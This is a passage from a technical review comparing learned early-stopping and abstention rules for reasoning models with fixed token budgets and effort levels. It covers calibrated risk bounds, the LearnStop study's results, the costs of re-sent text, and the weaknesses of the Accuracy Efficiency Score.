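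A fixed lower threshold would stop a trace only when the model's confidence fell. A stuck model often just stays unsure, so Wang and colleagues raise the threshold as the trace gets longer:

```
lower(t)  =  l + (u − l) / ( 1 + exp( −c · (tokens so far − s · budget) ) )
```

The threshold rises from about l to about u as the model uses its budget. The parameter c sets how steeply it rises, and s sets the fraction of the budget at which it is halfway between l and u. With l = 0, u = 0.9 and s = 0.5, a model that has used half its budget needs a confidence of at least 0.45 to continue.

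The benefit of adding the lower threshold depends on how many questions the model can't solve. Wang and colleagues mixed AIME and GPQA questions in three proportions. When solvable questions outnumbered unsolvable ones by three to one, the upper threshold alone produced most of the savings. When at least half were unsolvable, many traces never reached the upper threshold and ran to the end of the budget. Adding the lower threshold then gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens.

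The loss for giving up is the share of the remaining checkpoints at which the provisional answer would have been right. If the answer would have been right only at the last two of ten remaining checkpoints, the loss is 0.2, even though the model would have answered correctly had it continued to the end. A 5% limit on this loss therefore allows the policy to give up on more than 5% of solvable questions, particularly those the model solves late.

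The two thresholds also interact. Wang and colleagues set the upper one first, then the lower one. If the lower threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, the error rate among the remaining answers rises above the limit set for the upper threshold. They expect this only when the lower threshold fails badly on new data.

### A bound that needs no labelled questions

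*Calibration-Free Early Stopping* proposes a stopping rule that needs no calibration set. The rule tracks how many successive provisional answers agree. It works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets at each checkpoint that this number will be above its recent average. If the number has no upward trend, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 units, however many checkpoints there are. The model stops reasoning when the gambler reaches 20 units. A second gambler bets that the number will fall, and the model gives up if that gambler reaches 20 units first.

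This rule scored 57.4% using at most half of the tokens, compared with 44.1% for the best version of Conformal Thinking with both thresholds. With only upper thresholds, the scores were much closer, at 56.7% and 54.5%.

But the 5% refers to false alarms about the signal, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't limit wrong answers. If a model settles steadily on a wrong answer, the signal really does trend upward, so the rule stops the model and the guarantee still holds. For a strict limit on errors, the paper recommends adding a calibration step, which again requires labelled questions.

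### Abstention with its own reward

Conformal Thinking's accuracy figures count giving up as a wrong answer. Davidov and colleagues, whose work appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, instead give it a fixed reward r, the value of the fallback. If the policy abstains on a share a of questions and is right on a share S of the rest, its expected reward is

```
J  =  a · r + (1 − a) · S
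```

At each token, their rule abstains if V, the chance that the finished answer will be right, is below a threshold r. They calculate V for the original model, which never abstains, because a value for the abstaining model would depend on its later decisions to abstain.

With exact values of V, this rule provably never earns less than answering everything or deciding from the question alone. But it can earn less than a rule that waits. Suppose r is 0.3 and a trace has a 0.25 chance of ending correctly. After the next paragraph, the chance will be either 0.5 or 0, with equal probability. The rule abstains now and earns 0.3. Waiting earns an expected 0.5 if the chance rises and 0.3 from abstaining if it falls, or 0.4 on average. The reward doesn't penalize token use, so abstaining early saves tokens but gains nothing in J over abstaining just before the answer is final.

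They also prove that the rule is optimal if the underlying model is the best possible. This result has little practical use because the reward depends only on the question and the text, so the best possible model would write a correct answer to every question that has one and would have no reason to abstain.

A small classifier estimates V from the model's hidden states. It is trained on finished traces, with every token in a trace labeled by whether the final answer was right. The rule was compared with the same kind of classifier used only once, either before the first token or at a fixed token, and with asking the model whether it could answer.

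Two small models answered 87% and 88% of GSM8K questions correctly. When they abstained on 10% of the questions, 92% of their remaining answers were correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 43% of OlympiadBench questions correctly. When it abstained on 90% of the questions, 91% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 75% for the best alternative. A classifier trained on GSM8K worked nearly as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself.

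These figures leave out the right answers that the policy gave up. The policy answered a tenth of the questions and got 91% of those right, or about 9% of all questions. The model would have answered about another 34% of all questions correctly, but the policy abstained on them. Abstaining this often is worthwhile only if the fallback is worth more than about 0.38. On GSM8K, even abstaining on 10% of the questions gave up right answers to 4–5% of all questions.

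Deciding whether to abstain during the reasoning also saves fewer tokens than deciding from the question alone. At an abstention rate of 10%, the rule saved 63–86% as many tokens as the same classifier did when used before the first token. At a rate of 90%, it saved 92–95% as many.

Davidov and colleagues set the threshold to aim for a chosen abstention rate, and on new data the actual rate was within 1.2 percentage points of that target on average. This controls how often the model abstains, but it does not limit how many of the abandoned questions the model would have solved with full reasoning. Learn-then-Test could limit this number by counting each such question as a loss.

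### Averages, subgroups and new questions

All the calibrated bounds apply to an average over questions. Suppose a tenth of a service's questions are hard, and stopping early causes errors on 30% of those and 1% of the others. The overall risk is 3.9%, so the policy meets a 5% target despite the 30% error rate on hard questions. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) raises this objection to a related method, which chooses for each question whether to reason at all, and treats a full guarantee for every question as impossible. A developer can certify separate groups of questions instead, but each group needs its own calibration set. A 5% target at 95% confidence requires at least 59 questions per group, and several hundred if the policy is to save much.

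The bounds also assume that later questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. Policies in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* exceeded their risk target in 18 of 44 cases where the task changed. A difference in trace length alone can cause such failures. When Wang and colleagues calibrated on questions with short traces and tested on questions with long ones, the lower threshold made the model give up on too many solvable questions, because the threshold's schedule depends on how long traces usually are. The upper threshold was more reliable, except when the signal was the number of tokens. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same weakness in length-based rules for detecting questions with no proper answer. When the rules were calibrated on GSM8K, their false-alarm rate drifted from its target on question sets with shorter or longer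 traces.

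## Whether a learned rule saves more than a fixed budget

Calibration can keep a stopping policy's errors below a limit, but it doesn't show that the policy was worth building. The simplest policy is a static budget, which caps reasoning at the same length for every question. When a trace reaches the cap, the program cuts it off and prompts the model to answer.

### The case for setting the amount by hand

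A fixed budget caps the length of every reasoning trace, so the operator of a service knows the maximum cost and wait in advance. It needs no training data or access to the model's activations, and it requires only one provisional answer per question. It also lets the user balance accuracy against speed, which is better than leaving the choice to a classifier because the user knows how much each matters.

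Learned rules don't always beat a fixed budget. CaRT did in its medical test, but Thought Calibration showed no clear advantage on MATH-500, and neither did BELT on older programming problems.

A fixed budget sets the same limit for every question, so a limit long enough for the hardest question the model can solve does little to shorten its work on easy ones.

### Budget forcing, thinking budgets and effort levels

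*s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) introduced budget forcing, an early way to control how long a model reasons. The program shortens a trace by inserting the marker that ends reasoning, so the model has to answer. It lengthens a trace by suppressing that marker and adding the word "Wait", after which the model keeps reasoning.

Commercial developers then let users request a number of reasoning tokens. For the Gemini 2.5 models, Google's *Gemini thinking* lists budgets of up to 32,768 tokens for Pro and 24,576 for Flash. It warns that the model may use more or fewer tokens than requested, so the budget was a target rather than a cut-off.

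Newer models have largely replaced the token budget with a few named levels. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude Fable 5.1 and several other recent Claude models return an error if a request sets a thinking budget in tokens. Anthropic's *Effort*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, describes five levels from "low" to "max" and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a lower level, the model still thinks about difficult problems, but less than it would at a higher one. The level also affects how many tool calls the model makes. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* likewise treats Gemini 3's levels as relative allowances.

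Within a level, the model determines how much to reason. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* explains that the model may answer a simple factual question without reasoning. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, those models also adjust how much they reason to the difficulty of the task at every level.

An effort level therefore adjusts a stopping rule that is already part of the model, rather than setting a fixed budget. It works much as a penalty per token would, except that the user isn't told the size of the penalty. Anthropic and Google don't state how many tokens a level uses, and Anthropic advises developers to test the levels again on their own tasks when they change models. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic reports that "high", the default, already gives most of the gain in capability, and that "max" often adds little to the level below it. The lowest level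 makes the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early in long agent prompts.

A developer who needs a firm limit can also cap a response's total output. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that the model doesn't adjust the length of its reasoning to fit this cap. If the model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, the developer pays for those tokens and may get a truncated answer or none. OpenAI gives the same warning and suggests leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first. The fixed budgets that researchers test are more useful than an output cap because they end the reasoning and still get an answer.

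### One error limit for both kinds of rule

In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) compared fixed budgets with a learned rule under the same limit on errors. They tested 15 of the 20 possible combinations of four models and five benchmarks. The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, AQuA (multiple-choice math word problems) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects).

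The learned rule, LearnStop, has the model give a provisional answer at up to 14 checkpoints. At each one, a logistic regression estimates whether stopping is safe, and the model stops once the estimate passes a threshold. The regression's eight features cover the trace's length, the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the agreement between successive answers and the frequency of words such as "wait". For most benchmarks, the regression was trained on 500 labeled questions.

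Both kinds of rule had to keep the lost-correct risk below 5%, certified with 95% confidence by Learn-then-Test. Dong, Qin and Shah used half of the test questions to certify a range of budgets and thresholds, then picked the budget and the threshold that saved the most. They measured the savings on the other half and repeated the process for 50 random splits of the questions.

They also made the comparison fair by trying static budgets at intervals of 128 or 256 tokens. Limiting the static budget to LearnStop's 14 checkpoints reduced its savings by 2.7 percentage points on average, which would have overstated the learned rule's advantage.

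The 5% limit is a share of all questions, including those the model can't answer. With full reasoning, the model answers about 62% of GPQA Diamond correctly, so a policy can lose about 8% of the questions the model would have solved and stay within the limit.

### Where each kind of rule saves more

On average, the static budget saved 20.5% of tokens and LearnStop saved 22.7%. The differences between settings are much larger than this 2.2-point gap. Each cell in the table gives the static budget's saving, then LearnStop's.

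| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.1%, 45.7% | 33.6%, 50.6% | 16.5%, 8.2% | 1.3%, 0.0% |
| MATH-500 | 13.7%, 25.2% | 18.3%, 28.7% | 22.9%, 18.8% | 21.2%, 14.9% |
| AQuA | 18.7%, 29.1% | – | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 4.0%, 11.0% | 4.7%, 19.2% | – | – |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1%, 26.0% | 33.4%, 19.2% | 24.2%, 19.8% | 30.2%, 23.9% |

LearnStop had its clearest lead with the Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500, where it saved 10.4 to 17.0 points more than the static budget. Its accuracy there was 2.4 to 2.9 points below that of full reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, the static budget saved 4.4 to 14.3 points more than LearnStop with all four models.

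The model seems to matter as much as the benchmark. Across the nine Qwen3 settings, LearnStop saves an average of 28.3%, against 21.3% for the static budget, and leads in seven. Across the six settings with the distilled models, it saves an average of 14.3%, against 19.4%, and trails in all six. Its overall lead of 2.2 points therefore depends on which models and benchmarks were in the study, and is a poor forecast for any particular service.

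Some of the individual gaps are uncertain too. When Dong, Qin and Shah sampled new traces for Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, LearnStop ranged from 5.2 points behind to 3.4 points ahead. On GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, its lead stayed between 15.7 and 19.4 points. Its 14.6-point lead on GPQA Diamond falls to 3.7 points when the two rules are compared at the same measured risk instead of the same target risk. The certified static budget was very cautious there because it had only 99 calibration questions.

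Rules that use a single signal did worse. Dong, Qin and Shah tested the confidence of the provisional answer (the signal behind DEER), its entropy, the number of successive answers that agree, and sudden rises in confidence. A policy that could choose among all four saved less than the static budget in 13 of the 15 settings, and a rule using agreement alone saved less in 14. If a signal sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer, only a cautious threshold can meet a 5% limit, and such a threshold stops few traces early. Dividing the error allowance among four signals also made certification harder. These were simple versions of the signals, so the results can't be used to rank the published methods.

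A linear hidden-state classifier had no clear advantage over the static budget either. With Qwen3-8B, it saved 14.1% on MATH-500 and 18.9% on MMLU-Pro. It was poor at predicting when stopping was safe, so a better classifier might save more.

### Questions that full reasoning gets wrong

Lost-correct risk excludes questions that full reasoning gets wrong, so the static budget can cut every long trace on those questions without adding to its risk. A learned rule may let the model continue on them because its answers never look settled. Full reasoning fails on 18–41% of MMLU-Pro questions, depending on the model, but with Qwen3 it fails on only 3–8% of GSM8K and MATH-500 questions. On MMLU-Pro, stopping early on the questions that full reasoning gets wrong contributed 12.3 to 19.8 points to the static budget's saving and 8.0 to 16.2 points to LearnStop's.

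This explains only part of LearnStop's deficit. By these figures, questions the model gets wrong even with full reasoning account for about 80% of the gap with Qwen3-8B but only 40% with Qwen3-32B, where the gap is largest. The rest comes from questions it answers correctly. The confidence features may be partly responsible, because removing them raised LearnStop's saving on MMLU-Pro with all four models, by 1.1 to 7.2 points.

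On GPQA Diamond, LearnStop saves more than a fixed budget even though full reasoning gets 37–38% of the questions wrong, so the share of failures doesn't by itself determine which method saves more. LearnStop probably does better here because some right answers arrive very late. For one in ten of the questions that the Qwen3 models solve, the provisional answer becomes reliably right only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 3,100 on MMLU-Pro. A fixed budget large enough for these questions hardly shortens the reasoning on the others.

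### The safe-to-stop label

Many classifiers learn to predict whether the provisional answer is right. LearnStop learns whether stopping would lose the question:

```
safe = 0   if the provisional answer is wrong and the full answer is right
safe = 1   otherwise
```

The correctness label and the safe-to-stop label differ only when the answers at the checkpoint and at the end are both wrong. Suppose the right answer is 12, and a trace gives 15 at a checkpoint and 18 at the end. The correctness label is 0, which trains the classifier to continue even though continuing gains nothing. The safe-to-stop label is 1. In BELT's terms, stopping is unsafe only if Now is 0 and End is 1.

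With the correctness label, the same classifier saved 3.6 to 9.7 points less for the Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500. On MMLU-Pro, its deficit against the static budget grew to between 11.3 and 22.6 points. It saved an average of 18.2% over all 15 settings, compared with 20.5% for the static budget, so the choice of label is enough to reverse the average ranking. The correctness label still saved more than the new label in three settings, two of them with distilled models on MATH-500.

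The safe-to-stop label is also the same whether the answer is ready or the question is hopeless, so a service that passes hopeless questions to a person would need to predict separately whether each answer is correct.

### The error limit and the price of re-sent text

A looser error limit allows much larger savings. The average lead of the learned rule barely changes:

| Limit on lost-correct risk | Static budget | LearnStop |
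|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.5% | 22.7% |
| 10% | 36.7% | 39.8% |
| 15% | 48.3% | 50.6% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 59.2% |

In 8 of the 15 settings, however, which rule is better changes at least once between the 5% and 20% limits. With Qwen3-32B on GPQA Diamond, LearnStop goes from 14.6 points ahead to 3.6 behind. With the same model on MMLU-Pro, it goes from 14.3 points behind to 2.0 ahead. A comparison at one limit is therefore of little use to an operator who chooses another.

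The savings so far assume that provisional answers are nearly free. That is realistic on an operator's own server, where the program can branch off from reasoning it already holds in memory, and each provisional answer adds only 4 to 11 tokens on average. Through an API without this feature, the program has to send the prompt and all the reasoning so far to get each provisional answer, and send them again to resume the trace. If p is the price of a re-sent token relative to a generated one, the cost of a question is

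```
cost = reasoning tokens + answer tokens + p · re-sent tokens
```

Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and LearnStop stops after 1,024 tokens of reasoning, at its seventh checkpoint. By then it has re-sent 6,420 tokens. At p = 0.25, a typical price for ordinary input, these cost as much as 1,605 generated tokens, which is more than the reasoning cost. A static budget of 1,024 tokens sends its 1,124 tokens once, which costs as much as 281 generated tokens.

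The table shows the savings with Qwen3-32B at the 5% limit. A price of 0.025 is typical of services that discount text they have recently processed.

| Price of re-sent text | GSM8K: static | GSM8K: LearnStop | MMLU-Pro: static | MMLU-Pro: LearnStop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6% | 50.6% | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| 0.025 | 32.6% | 44.5% | 32.6% | 5.3% |
| 0.25 | 23.6% | 0.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |

At the highest price, every certified version of LearnStop with 14 checkpoints costs more than full reasoning, so the operator would not use it. On GSM8K and MATH-500 with the Qwen3 models, its advantage disappears at prices between 0.026 and 0.079. Using fewer checkpoints preserves the advantage at higher prices. With four, it lasts up to a price of 0.34 on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B. But fewer checkpoints also mean fewer chances to stop, and with only two, the saving at a price of zero falls from 50.6% to 23.7%.

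These prices affect bills much more than waiting times. On a server running Qwen3-8B, the average response time fell in proportion to the number of tokens generated. LearnStop took only 2–4% more time per generated token than full reasoning, even when the server had to reprocess the earlier reasoning for every provisional answer.

The static budget shortened the slowest requests more than LearnStop did, as one would expect from a hard limit. On MMLU-Pro, 90% of requests finished within 48 seconds with the static budget, 63 seconds with LearnStop and 139 seconds with full reasoning.

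### Choosing between them, and changing the task

An operator doesn't have to choose between a learned rule and a fixed budget in advance. Dong, Qin and Shah certified both on the same calibration questions, split the error allowance equally between them, and used whichever was cheaper. When re-sent text was free, this saved 23.7% on average, slightly more than using either kind everywhere. Using LearnStop everywhere would give up as much as 27.4 points in one setting when re-sent text has a price of 0.025, and using the static budget everywhere would give up as much as 17.0 points when re-sent text is free.

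Choosing between a learned rule and a fixed budget works badly when there are few calibration questions. On GPQA Diamond with Qwen3-32B, the combined procedure saved 7.6%, while LearnStop alone saved 19.2%. With only 99 questions, halving the error allowance reduces the number of permitted losses from one to zero.

LearnStop also needs labeled questions for training. With only 50 training questions, it kept at least three quarters of its advantage in two of the seven settings where it leads, and less than half in four. Its savings offset the computation needed to generate the full set of training traces after about 2,200 to 5,200 requests, not counting the work of finding the right answers.

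Although the learned rule responds to each question individually, it was no safer than the fixed budget on a new task. Each exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of the 44 task changes, nearly always after a move to a task with longer traces. With Qwen3-8B, the fixed budget lost 22.6% of the questions after a move from GSM8K to MATH-500, and LearnStop lost 21.6%.

In the other direction, both policies were mostly safe but too cautious. The static budget saved 6.7% on average, compared with 24.3% for a budget calibrated on the new task. LearnStop kept more of its possible saving, 14.8% out of 28.0%.

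Recalibrating on the new task brought the average risk back below 5% in all 44 cases. It is hard to know when to recalibrate, because a policy in use cuts off the reasoning that would reveal a loss. To detect one, the operator has to keep letting the model finish reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers. Ordinary changes in a service's traffic are probably smaller than a move from one benchmark to another, so failures may be less severe in practice.

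### What a fair comparison requires

Comparing a learned rule only with full reasoning credits the rule with savings that any sensible limit would achieve. The baseline should be a fixed budget with the same accuracy or certified risk, tuned as carefully as the learned rule.

Comparing methods at single settings can also mislead, because a method can always save more tokens by giving up accuracy. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) includes a fixed token budget among its baselines. It varies every method's threshold to plot accuracy against token use, then compares the areas under the curves. The curves themselves are more useful than the areas, because two methods can have equal areas and still differ greatly at the levels of accuracy users would accept.

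The measured savings also depend on how tokens are counted. On GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, LearnStop saves 45.7% of tokens if each provisional answer ends at the first line break. If each answer is counted at its maximum of 48 tokens, LearnStop saves only 23.8%, less than the static budget's 33.1%. Papers also differ on whether to count the final answer. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) counts only the reasoning trace, while *BFS-PO* (2026) includes the answer in one set of tests and leaves it out in another.

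Counting only the tokens in the reasoning trace misses any reasoning the model does in its answer. On GSM8K, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model ends its trace after only 189 tokens on average and does much of its reasoning in the answer. It gets 89.2% of questions right when it can write that answer freely and 83.2% when it must be brief. The static budget saves more than LearnStop (16.5% against 8.2%) if the brief answer is used as the result of full reasoning, but LearnStop saves more (19.6% against 9.4%) if the free answer is used. A test should therefore count the tokens in the complete response and report answer length with and without early stopping.

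The same applies to retrained models, which may skip the trace and reason in the answer. Dong, Qin and Shah counted all the tokens of AdaptThink-7B, a version of the distilled 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason less. It used 36.4% fewer tokens than the original on GSM8K and 56.3% fewer on MATH-500, with slightly higher accuracy on both. The best certified stopping rule on the original model saved 19.6% and 24.9%. On MMLU-Pro, AdaptThink saved 19.6% and the static budget saved 28.5%. AdaptThink also got 9.5% of the questions there wrong that the original got right, and its training does not guarantee a limit on such losses.

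### The Accuracy Efficiency Score

Many papers combine accuracy and length into one number, the Accuracy Efficiency Score (AES), which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) attributes to a 2025 paper by Luo and colleagues. Let p and L be a method's accuracy and average length, and p₀ and L₀ those of the original model.

```
AES = α · (L₀ − L)/L₀  +  β · (p − p₀)/p₀     if p ≥ p₀
AES = α · (L₀ − L)/L₀  −  γ · (p₀ − p)/p₀     if p < p₀
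```

The survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) gives default weights of α = 1, β = 3 and γ = 5. With these weights, a 1% relative loss of accuracy cancels a 5% saving in tokens. The weights express a preference, and a different one can change which method wins, as it does for AdaptThink and the static budget on MMLU-Pro. The original model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 57.7%.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens saved | AES with γ = 5 | AES with γ = 7 |
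|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink-7B | 56.7% | 19.6% | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| Static budget | 55.9% | 28.5% | 0.129 | 0.067 |

The static budget wins with the default weight γ but loses once γ is above about 6.4, because a higher γ penalizes lost accuracy more.

The score also gives tokens a different weight on each benchmark, because it measures changes in accuracy and token count relative to the original model. On GSM8K, where Qwen3-32B gets 96.6% right with traces of 932 tokens, losing one percentage point of accuracy cancels a saving of about 48 tokens. On GPQA Diamond, where Qwen3-8B gets 61.1% right with 6,809 tokens, the same loss cancels a saving of about 557. A user who pays a fixed price per token would not trade accuracy for tokens at such different rates.

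Random error also lowers the score on average, because accuracy losses count for more than gains. Suppose a method leaves true accuracy unchanged, but a small test puts it 2% above or below the original with equal chance. The accuracy term is then +0.06 or −0.10, which averages −0.02. A positive score means only that a method beats full reasoning under these weights, and the static budget in the table also has a positive score.
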